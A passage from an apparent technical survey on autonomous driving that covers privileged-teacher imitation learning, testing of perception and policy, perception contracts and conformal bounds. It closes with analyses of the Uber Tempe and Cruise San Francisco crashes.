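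DAgger doesn't solve this, because its labels come from the same teacher. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested both DAgger and behaviour cloning in a grid world where the teacher knows about obstacles on every side and the student sees only the three squares in front. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 12% of trials and DAgger in 15%. When the student received the teacher's observations instead, every copying method matched or came close to the teacher, which confirms that the missing information caused the failure.

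### When copying still works

The student can sometimes work out from earlier images what the current one doesn't show. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) gives conditions under which copying a fully informed expert is sound. These conditions exclude cases where the expert acts differently in states that the student cannot distinguish.

How long past images stay useful depends on how predictable the world is. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, compared copying with reinforcement learning on simulated walking robots whose policies received the last few observations. When the robots' movements followed exactly from their actions, copying with DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and trained faster. When the team added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning from the observations did better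 relative to copying, and at higher noise levels it outperformed it. Giving the student more past observations didn't close the gap. Street traffic is closer to the noisy case, because a pedestrian behind a van may stop or turn round.

Song and colleagues also found that, in tests with a noise level of 0.2, students did better when their teachers had trained with more noise than when they had trained at that exact level. A teacher trained with more noise tends to act similarly in similar situations, so confusing two of them hurts the student's performance less.

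Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see in a search task. Students did close to their best when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther.

### Ways to change the training

Several methods make the teacher easier to copy. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains the teacher and student together and deducts reward from the teacher when its actions differ from those the student would choose. In Mammadov and colleagues' grid world, this raised the student's success rate from 12% to 74% but lowered the teacher's from 100% to 95%. Warrington and colleagues retrain the teacher to maximise the reward the student earns by copying it.

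Mammadov and colleagues instead limit the information that reaches the teacher's policy. They train two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, so that their outputs match for the same moment and differ for different moments. Information that only the teacher has doesn't help the encoders do this, so the teacher's encoding tends to leave it out. The policy then learns from that encoding by reinforcement learning, and at run time the student's encoder replaces the teacher's.

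This method succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on three small simulated tasks, where behaviour cloning had succeeded in 12% to 28%. When the reward was allowed to change the encoders, the hidden information leaked back in and success fell to between 18% and 71%. Even without that change, there is no guarantee that the encoders remove all private information.

Another option is to keep the teacher unchanged and have the student imitate it only where the student's observations allow. Weihs and colleagues train an extra network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observation. The student imitates the teacher where this prediction is accurate and learns mainly from reward where it is not. This requires a task where the student can find the right behaviour by trial and error.

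### Restricting a driving teacher

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) took the most direct approach in city driving, rewriting the teacher by hand. The team started from PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that drives in the CARLA simulator using the exact position and motion of every road user. Students that copied PDM-Lite had stopped improving while they still drove much worse than it did. The team identified three mismatches between the teacher and its students, in visibility, uncertainty and intent.

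To reduce the visibility mismatch, the teacher now ignores road users that the student's cameras can't see, given their size, the weather and the time of day. It also responds only to traffic lights that the cameras can capture. The student doesn't receive the speed limit and often can't see a speed limit sign, so the teacher drives no faster than the nearby traffic, even where the limit is higher.

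The uncertainty mismatch concerns objects that the student can see but cannot measure exactly. PDM-Lite could pass close to another car because it had access to that car's speed and acceleration. The new teacher brakes near visible hazards even when it predicts no collision, and it slows down at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the approaching vehicles as larger than they are.

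These extra rules matter because hiding objects from a rule-based teacher makes it consistent but not careful. If the teacher ignored everyone behind the van, it would keep its speed on all 10,000 drives, for an average loss of 4. A hand-written program doesn't learn from the resulting collisions, so its designers have to make it cautious themselves.

The intent mismatch is the opposite case, because the student needed *more* information. The teacher follows a detailed route, while the student received a single point to aim for. If that point was in the next lane, the student steered straight at it regardless of traffic. If it was behind the car, as can happen on a roundabout, the planned path became unusable. The team removed a small recurrent unit that had added the point late in the network's processing, and fed the point in alongside the sensor features. They then supplied the previous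 and next points as well as the current one.

The table shows the student's driving score out of 100 after each change. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres.

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original teacher's driving | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on the restricted teacher's driving | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Recurrent unit also removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
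| Three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, more sensors and other upgrades | 62 | 95.2 |

Only the difference between the first and second rows shows the effect of restricting the teacher. The network and the amount of data stayed the same, and each score is an average over three trained networks. The student improved because the new demonstrations were easier to learn from, not because the teacher drove better. Both versions of the teacher scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive the score went from 97.0 to 96.8.

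That step accounts for less than a third of the total improvement on Longest6 v2 and about an eighth on Bench2Drive. Nguyen and colleagues also made the visibility and uncertainty changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the 11.5-point gain came from hiding road users and how much from wider safety margins.

The final student still did badly on long routes in a town it had not trained in, scoring 3.5 compared with 36.3 for PDM-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between student and teacher to the covariate shift that comes with behaviour cloning. They leave open whether similar restrictions would help with learned teachers or human demonstrations.

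### Learning from drawn camera views

Developers can avoid the mismatch by giving the policy only camera views from the start. *Pictura*, published in July 2026 by a group at the car-parts supplier Valeo and its academic partners, describes a simulator that makes this fast enough for self-play. At every step, it renders views from four cameras on each vehicle, each 96 by 54 pixels. Walls and parked cars block the view as they would on a street. The policy, Alberti, learned from these images by reinforcement learning alone, over about 35 million kilometres of driving.

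Alberti had to learn how to handle blind spots on its own. A vehicle that collides in this simulator loses reward and stays where it is for the rest of the episode. If driving fast towards a blind corner sometimes ends in a collision that could not be predicted from the image, the policy can get more reward by slowing down at every such corner. The copying student in the van example never learned this precaution.

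The group compared Alberti with two policies that received lists of numbers instead of images. The "full" policy received all the usual information, while the "reduced" one lacked other vehicles' speeds and the car's own offset and angle in its lane. Both still received information about road users hidden from view. The results below are for normal traffic density.

| Measure | Alberti | Reduced state | Full state |
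|---|---|---|---|
| *Training world* | | | |
| Vehicles causing a collision | 6.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Vehicles running a red light | 5.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Goals reached per vehicle | 11.2 | 12.8 | 15.4 |
| *Real road layouts* | | | |
| Vehicles causing a collision | 0.6% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 1.4% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Vehicles reaching their goal | 86% | 59% | 72% |

In the training world, Alberti was clearly worse than the other policies at avoiding collisions and stopping for red lights. The group suggests that traffic lights are hard for Alberti to read because they cover only a few pixels, while the other policies receive each light's colour directly. On layouts taken from Waymo's recordings of real roads, Alberti did best on every measure, but those layouts contained no traffic lights, so they did not test Alberti's main weakness.

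The better transfer probably has little to do with hidden road users. If privileged information were the cause, the reduced policy should have transferred better than the full one, but it did worse. *Pictura* attributes the difference to the form of the input. A drawn street looks much the same on either set of maps, whereas lists of lane measurements change more. The list-fed policies were also sensitive to how finely the map divided its lines, and the group had to cut long segments into 5-metre pieces to get the best results.

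The images were all flat-coloured drawings, without textures or lighting. Each type of road user had its own colour, so a pedestrian was much easier to recognise than in a photograph. Alberti still needs adapting to real cameras. Training from images also took 32 graphics processors, compared with four for each policy that took a list as input.

### Evidence from removed objects and blind corners

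To find out which road users affected each policy, the group deleted them one at a time from frozen scenes and recalculated the policy's output. They measured the change in the probability of braking:

ΔP = P(brake | road user present) − P(brake | road user deleted)

They also measured the change in the policy's estimate of its future reward. Across 88,000 deletions in 16 scenes, Alberti's responses shrank as more of the road user was hidden, and reached zero when no part of the road user was visible. The full-state policy still responded to road users who were completely hidden.

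Alberti's network has no memory, so its zero was guaranteed: deleting something that doesn't appear in the current images leaves the network's input, and therefore its output, unchanged. For the same reason, Alberti would stop reacting to a pedestrian as soon as she walked behind the van. The full-state policy's response is the informative result, because a student trained to copy that policy would have to reproduce reactions to people who don't appear in its camera images.

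The group also tested how this affects driving. They took recorded situations in which a car approached a blind corner with another vehicle hidden behind it, and let each policy take over from the same starting point. Over hundreds of these pairs of runs, Alberti approached more slowly and was further from the other vehicle when it came into view. Both policies then slowed down at similar rates, so Alberti's extra margin came from its approach speed.

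At similar corners with no vehicle behind them, Alberti was just as cautious, while the full-state policy accelerated. Accelerating is reasonable for a policy whose input shows that the road is empty, but dangerous for a student that learns to copy it without that information. *Pictura* didn't test this by training a student on the full-state policy. The evidence that such demonstrations harm a driving student comes from LEAD.

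A policy that receives a list of objects could in principle learn the same caution if the simulator removed hidden road users from the policy's input but still let the vehicle collide with them. The van and the walls would have to stay in the input so that the policy could learn where people may be hidden. Removing road users at random, as some simulators do, is a poor substitute because a pedestrian in plain view is then as likely to disappear as one behind a van, and the policy can't learn to slow down for the van.

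### A check for reliance on hidden objects

Anyone with a simulator and a trained teacher can run the deletion test before training a student:

1. Freeze a scene in which a pedestrian is completely hidden from the student's sensors, and has been for as long as the student's memory lasts.
2. Record the teacher's action probabilities.
3. Delete the pedestrian, leave everything else unchanged, and record them again.
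4. Repeat with pedestrians who are partly or fully visible.

If the probability of braking beside the van falls from 90% to 5% when the hidden pedestrian disappears, the teacher is using information that the student won't have. Step 4 needs visible pedestrians as a control, because a teacher that ignores all pedestrians would also show no change in step 3. Other road users should stay in place, since a car that has stopped for the hidden pedestrian is a clue that the student could use too.

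A teacher can pass this test and still drive past every van at full speed, so the approach speed needs a separate check. Suppose a pedestrian could first become visible 8 metres ahead, and the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At 10 m/s, it needs 3 + 100/12, or about 11.3, metres to stop. To stop within 8 metres, the teacher should approach at no more than about 8.2 m/s, whether or not anyone is behind the van.

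## Testing the two halves and the whole

A split system lets engineers test perception and the policy separately before they test them together. They usually start with fast tests that need few resources and cover only part of the system.

| Test | What it can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Perception on labelled recordings | Missed objects, wrong positions, poorly calibrated probabilities | Whether an error would change how the car drives |
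| Policy in a simulator that supplies the true state | Bad decisions based on correct information | Bad decisions based on wrong information |
| The same simulator with perception errors added | Errors that the policy can't tolerate | Errors that nobody thought to add |
| Whole system in a simulator that draws the sensor data | Delays, faulty connections, errors caused by the car's own driving | Errors that only real sensors make |
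| Whole system on the road | Anything that happens during the test | Events too rare to happen during the test |

### Testing each half alone

Tests on labelled recordings take minutes, whereas Schreier and colleagues needed days for closed-loop driving. But the recordings contain only views from where the recording car drove. A module that detects a parked van on every recorded approach may still miss it when a new policy drives half a metre further left.

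Engineers test the policy in object-level simulation, which draws no images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million kilometres of driving an hour on one machine. That is 360,000 times faster than real time, which keeps the cost below $5 per million kilometres.

Engineers often begin by replaying logged scenes with the policy in place of the human driver. The traffic is realistic, but the recorded road users can't react. If the policy brakes for the van earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may hit the policy's car. Some of Gigaflow's collisions in nuPlan happened for this reason.

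The next step is to vary the scenes. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a test engineer can draw a new scene in minutes, or change a log by adding road users or altering their speeds. Combining 15 approach speeds, 20 moments for a pedestrian to step out and 10 positions for the van gives 3,000 versions of one scene.

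*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives a reason to test the policy heavily. In its model of hazards at junctions, the policy's failure rate had by far the largest effect on accident risk. But the model assumes that perception rarely fails, so the result may not apply to a module that often fails in fog. Wong and colleagues point out that tests that give the policy a perfect state are also too optimistic, because the policy never has to deal with a pedestrian that perception missed and never brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there.

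### Misses that come in runs

The simplest way to add perception errors is to delete objects from the policy's input at random, at the miss rate measured on recordings. This can be badly misleading. Suppose the module misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If the frames are fully correlated, the module either detects her in all ten or misses her in all ten, and the probability that it misses her in all ten is 1%. The miss rate per frame is the same as when the frames are independent. At ten frames per second, ten misses last one second, in which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres.

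Real errors fall between these extremes, because low sun or a van that partly hides someone affects many frames in succession. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) predicts that distance errors also persist, with one overestimate likely to follow another. A *Markov chain* can represent this by making the error in each frame depend on the error in the previous one. If a miss continues into the next frame with probability q, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × q⁹. With q = 0.8, a run of misses lasts five frames on average, and the probability of ten in a row is about 1 in 750.

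Tracking software covers short gaps in detection by keeping objects in memory. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a miss rate of 1%, the probability of those 14 misses would be 10⁻²⁸ if frames were independent, but it is about 1 in 1,800 under the chain with q = 0.8. The right value of q also depends on conditions such as rain, so *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception software, allows the formula that connects single-frame errors to dangerous sequences to change with those conditions.

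*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the perception module in Apollo, an open-source driving system, with Markov chains. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. When the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

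When a pedestrian crossed the road, the simulated module detected her in every frame but sometimes lost her track, and with it her speed. As the chance of losing the track approached 50%, Apollo failed to predict her path and didn't brake. In another scene, the car failed to deal safely with a pedestrian standing in the road even when it had the pedestrian's exact position, so the fault was in the policy.

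### Building an error model from recordings

Those chains were hand-made. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted them to the errors of real perception software:

1. They ran Apollo's perception module on the 1,000 recorded scenes in nuScenes.
2. They paired each labelled object with a detection within 10 metres, or counted a miss.
3. They grouped the results by direction, distance and how much of the object was visible.
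4. For each group, they fitted a Markov chain for detection and a bell curve for position errors.

Each group needs seven numbers, two for the chain and five for the position errors. Some groups had few examples, so the fitting procedure pulled their values towards those of neighbouring zones.

The team built one model for a camera, one for lidar and one for all the sensors together, then ran each 500 times in three simulated scenes. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car with the camera model came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, while the cars with the other two models never did. Detection rates alone would not have revealed this difference, because the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. The near misses happened because its position errors were so large that the policy didn't predict a collision.

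The model treats each real object separately, so it can't produce a phantom or simulate low sun hiding several people at once. The nuScenes labels are also half a second apart, which is too far apart to measure short gaps. Wong and colleagues address some of these limits with a network that receives a top-down drawing of the scene, including the areas hidden from the sensors. It learns to produce the boxes the real module would have reported, including phantoms. Training needs only the module's recorded outputs and the true labels, so engineers can model a supplier's software without seeing its code.

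An error model is good enough if the car drives the same way with it as with the real perception module. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a proper check of a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the model's errors with those of the real module is easier but gives weaker evidence.

### Searching for the errors that matter

Many perception errors have no effect on driving, so adding them at random wastes much of the testing time. *Compositional falsification* first finds the situations in which an error could cause a crash, then searches for real errors only there. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, tested it on an emergency braking system that uses radar up to 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier beyond that. The method has four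 steps:

1. Simulate the system with a perfect classifier and record which starting speeds and distances avoid a collision.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that were safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one.
4. Search for pictures that fool the real classifier in those combinations, and run the full system with each.

The search would otherwise be infeasible, because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Dreossi and colleagues also reduced the pictures to three variables: a car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness.

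AlexNet, an image classifier, failed to recognise a car in the middle of a dark road. At 25 miles per hour and a distance of 40 metres, the error caused a collision. At 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, the system stopped in time despite the error. Another classifier failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the system relies on radar at that distance.

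In a second simulator, the team used a classifier that detected cows on the road with 95% accuracy. Most of the pictures that fooled it caused the car to hit the cow. The method can find failures like these, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the system is safe. All the AlexNet pictures showed the same desert road, so the search could not find errors caused by other backgrounds.

### A contract between perception and the policy

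A *contract* covers a whole range of errors instead of testing them one at a time. It has two parts:

- Perception promises that, under stated conditions, its estimate always lies in a set M(s) around the true state s.
- The policy's developers show that the car stays safe for every estimate in M(s).

If both parts hold, the car is safe under those conditions, and each team can check its part without the other's software.

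Take a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary van. It brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, and perception promises that its distance estimate is never more than 2 metres too long. The distance needed is

0.3 × 15 + 15² / (2 × 6) + 2 = 4.5 + 18.75 + 2 = 25.25 metres

The policy must therefore start braking by the time the *estimated* distance falls to 25.25 metres. The true distance is then at least 23.25 metres, which is the distance the car needs to stop.

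Now suppose that fog makes the estimate 5 metres too long. When the policy orders the car to brake, the van is only 20.25 metres away. The car travels 4.5 metres during the delay and has 15.75 metres left, so it hits the van at

√(15² − 2 × 6 × 15.75) = 6 m/s

The policy did its part, but the contract no longer guaranteed anything once perception broke its promise.

A limit on distance errors also doesn't cover missed detections. If perception is allowed to miss the van for up to 0.3 seconds, the car can travel another 4.5 metres before the policy reacts, so braking has to begin at 29.75 metres. Looser limits are easier for perception to meet, but they make the car brake earlier, and eventually no policy can allow for the errors and still drive usefully.

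### Learning the bound from data

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed contracts for trained perception systems. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes early work on lane keeping and on a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. Nobody can write down in advance how wrong a trained network might be, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, estimated the bound from examples. Their first system landed a simulated aircraft by using a camera to find the runway. They wanted at least 90% of position estimates to fall within the bound, with a sampling error ε of at most 1 percentage point and a 0.1% chance δ of exceeding that error. The number of examples required is

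ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(1,000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

The team used 40,000. Their software then calculated every path the aircraft could follow if the estimates stayed within the bound. Whenever some paths left the safe corridor, it divided the starting positions into smaller groups, removed the lighting conditions with the worst errors, and estimated a new bound. After 12 rounds, all the remaining paths were safe.

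Some of the conditions that the software removed were not obvious. Estimates were poor when the general light was close to normal but the sun was at an angle that caused glare on the runway. In dimmer light, sun from the same angle improved the estimates. In 30 new simulated landings under the approved conditions, 98.6% of estimates fell within the bound and every landing was safe. Under the removed conditions, 8 of 10 landings were unsafe.

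The team also flew a simulated racing drone through gates. Because the drone's perception was so sensitive, they asked for only 70% of estimates to fall within the bound. All 20 flights under the approved conditions were safe, compared with 1 of 20 outside them. These results support the method but don't prove it, because the safety theorem requires *every* estimate to fall within the bound, not just 70% or 90%.

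### Bounds with a stated probability

*Conformal prediction* gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Engineers record the largest perception error on each of N drives and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If they accept a failure probability of α, the bound is the error at position

(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 drives and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. A new drive is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its largest error has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound. This requires the drives to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 drives is equally likely. They aren't exchangeable if, for example, the new drive is in fog and the other 99 were in sunshine.

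Successive frames of one drive aren't exchangeable either, so the calculation uses one error per drive. Engineers could instead calculate a separate bound for each of T frames, but each bound would need a failure probability of α/T. With 90 frames and α = 5%, they would need at least 1,799 drives. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys ways to use such bounds to design controllers, verify systems in advance and monitor them while they run.

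A single error bound for a whole drive can be too loose, because the hardest place on the route determines it. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calculated separate bounds for different regions of the state space, then worked out every state the system could reach if the errors stayed within those bounds.

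They tested this on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and on a small racing car with lidar. The calculations showed that most versions of the racing car would stay at least 20 centimetres from the walls if the bounds held. Each calculation took about 100 to 280 hours. A 95% guarantee still allows one run in 20 to break the bounds. To reduce this to one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 recorded runs, so conformal prediction, like direct testing, needs a very large amount of data when failures are rare.

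### Testing the joined system

Once both halves have passed their own tests, engineers connect them in a simulator that draws the sensor data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reports tests of lane keeping and car following in the CARLA simulator on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe when the controllers received the true state, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when trained networks interpreted the camera images. The team chose difficult rain and fog for the other 45, so the failure rate doesn't represent ordinary driving.

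They then used a contract in reverse while the car was driving. Another network estimated which true states could have produced the current perception output, and the controller acted on the most dangerous of them. For example, if an estimate of 25 metres could come from a true distance of 20 to 27 metres, the controller would assume 20. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe combinations safe and increased the average driving time by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated range.

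A joined test can also reveal faults in the connection, such as the wrong timestamps that made parked vehicles appear to move in Zhu and colleagues' tests. But it is slow because, according to Wu and colleagues, photorealistic simulators draw only tens of frames per second. In 2020, Wong and colleagues objected that artists had to build the virtual worlds and that simulated sensor data differed from real data. CARLA originally had two towns with 4.3 kilometres of road. Reconstructions of real streets, as in HUGSIM, avoid the artists' work but still differ from photographs.

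### How often the bounds held

The studies of contracts and conformal prediction also checked their bounds on new data. The percentages for Mountain Car and the racing car are shares of whole runs, while the others are shares of single estimates.

| System | Share meant to fall within the bound | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | 90% | 98.6% |
| Drone racing | 70% | 93.6% |
| Car following in CARLA | 100% | 91.2% |
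| Mountain Car | 95% | 94.7% to 96.1% |
| Racing car | 95% | 96.6% to 97.7% |

All five systems ran in simulation. The car-following test used scenarios not in the training data, and it was the only one to fall well short of its target. The other tests stayed within the conditions the teams had used to set the bounds. Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images in a way the perception network had not seen in training, but they had set the bounds using runs with the same blur. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution of conditions stays the same after deployment.

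In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried to detect when a guarantee no longer applies. They built a model of perception errors in one environment and calculated the lowest success rate it allowed. They then used data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the model still fitted. In a simple task where an agent had to reach a target, the guaranteed minimum success rate was 58%, and the agent succeeded every time under the original conditions. When the team shifted the estimates of the target's position, the success rate fell to 50% and, with larger shifts, to 2.5%.

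The check gave the model a probability of 65% to 78% under the original conditions and zero in all ten shifted environments. The gap is this wide partly because Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts that they could not clearly classify. A check like this also needs true states from the new environment, so engineers must collect labelled data there before they can rely on the old guarantee.

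Road tests are the only ones that include every real source of error, but they are too slow to measure rare failures. A car would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it matches the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. This would take seven years of continuous driving at an average of 40 km/h. Gigaflow simulates the same distance in about 21 minutes, but without a real perception module. When engineers update perception, they can keep the results of tests that gave the policy the true state, but they have to repeat the tests that depend on perception's errors, including road tests.

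## Tracing crashes to the interface

After a crash, engineers have to decide which part of the system to repair. Contracts and injected errors help them find weaknesses in advance, and the crash log shows what the perception module reported and what the policy did next. When perception and policy are separate, engineers can correct the report and rerun the policy.

### Two runs of the same policy

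Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who stepped out from beside a parked van. The engineers go through the raw video and laser measurements by hand to establish where she was at each moment. They write this true state in the interface's usual format, feed it to the policy and record the action it chooses. Then they feed the policy the messages that the perception module actually sent, and compare the two actions.

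| Action on the true state | Action on the logged messages | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Perception or the interface |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The policy, or an interface that can't describe the danger |
| Safe | Safe | Something outside the replay, such as slow brakes |

If the logged messages are the only ones that lead to an unsafe action, the engineers look at the perception module's internal data. The interface is at fault if the module measured the pedestrian's position and speed but the message left them out, while perception is at fault if the module never measured them.

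If a policy acts unsafely when given the true state, the policy is usually at fault. To rule out the interface, engineers look for a harmless scene that would produce the same message. If one exists, no policy could have told the two scenes apart from the message alone. This happens, for example, when a pedestrian's feet are visible under a van but the message format has no field for them.

The replay has to keep the original timing, or any fault caused by late messages will disappear. The true state should also leave out anything no sensor could have detected, or else missing a person hidden behind a wall counts as a perception error. As in any open-loop test, the comparison is valid only until the replayed policy acts differently from the original.

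The public reports on the crashes below record what the perception system output and how the car responded. They don't give the results of both runs, but they often contain enough detail to work out what those results would probably be.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (20 metres per second), and the woman was walking towards that lane from the left.

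| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
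| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

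Uber's software had a prediction step between perception and the policy. It estimated each object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its past positions.

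This explains the switching in the table. Each time the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object with no past, so it had no speed for her and predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted until the next reading, the software predicted that she would follow the lane like a vehicle. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved more than 4 metres sideways, more than the width of a lane, between the first detection and the reading at 2.5 seconds.

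In the video from the car's forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, though the investigators found that the road was much better lit than it looks in the video. Radar and lidar had detected her more than 3 seconds before she appears in the video, so the sensors had located her early enough.

The lost history mattered because, by a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car could have stopped just in time, within its normal limits, if the software had predicted 2.5 seconds before impact that she would cross. The car was then about 47 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds and about 26 metres to reach full braking, then another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 42 metres.

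### Separating the causes in Tempe

The perception system also erred by never labelling her a pedestrian. Discarding the history was an interface fault, because the software had measured a series of positions but did not pass them to the step that needed them.

A third fault is that the software had no category for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians near a crosswalk, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still predict that such a person would cross if it labelled her a pedestrian continuously and measured her speed. Without a goal, however, the prediction depended entirely on her history, which the software kept discarding.

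Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. Even with a record of sideways movement, the software would still have assigned a "bicycle" the goal of following its lane, and the NTSB did not test how it would have resolved the conflict. A replay with the true state, in which the woman was consistently labeled "pedestrian", would probably have produced braking.

The one-second pause is another, separate fault. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so in an emergency the software delayed braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the pause began. If a collision was still unavoidable after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

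The NTSB named a different probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, then looked down again 6 seconds before impact and didn't look up for 5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety practices. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, rarely checked the videos of its operators, and switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no standalone operational safety division. Its operators trained for encounters with jaywalkers and told investigators that such encounters were routine. The company therefore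 knew that its cars would meet jaywalkers, but its software had no goal for them and it relied on one person to deal with them.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why and published the firm's report with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

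| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Tracks both correctly |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.3 | She is on the road ahead | Labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car is about to hit her | Starts to brake and steer, because the space ahead is occupied |
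| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Finds that it has not reached an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others | Treats this as a malfunction and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

Exponent judged that the car's first impact with the pedestrian may have been unavoidable. To miss her completely, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. The software had predicted that the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian would conflict, but it did not account for what would happen to either of them if they collided. Exponent counted this omission as a contributing factor.

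The dragging has a clearer explanation. After an impact, Cruise's collision detection system used the latest tracking data to work out which side of the car had been hit. By then, the car's body and the pedestrian's position on the ground had hidden most of her from the lidar sensors that supplied this data. They detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the system recorded a side impact.

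The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person. Because it had registered a side impact, it instead tried to stop in the outermost lane, to get the car out of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward to find another. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct.

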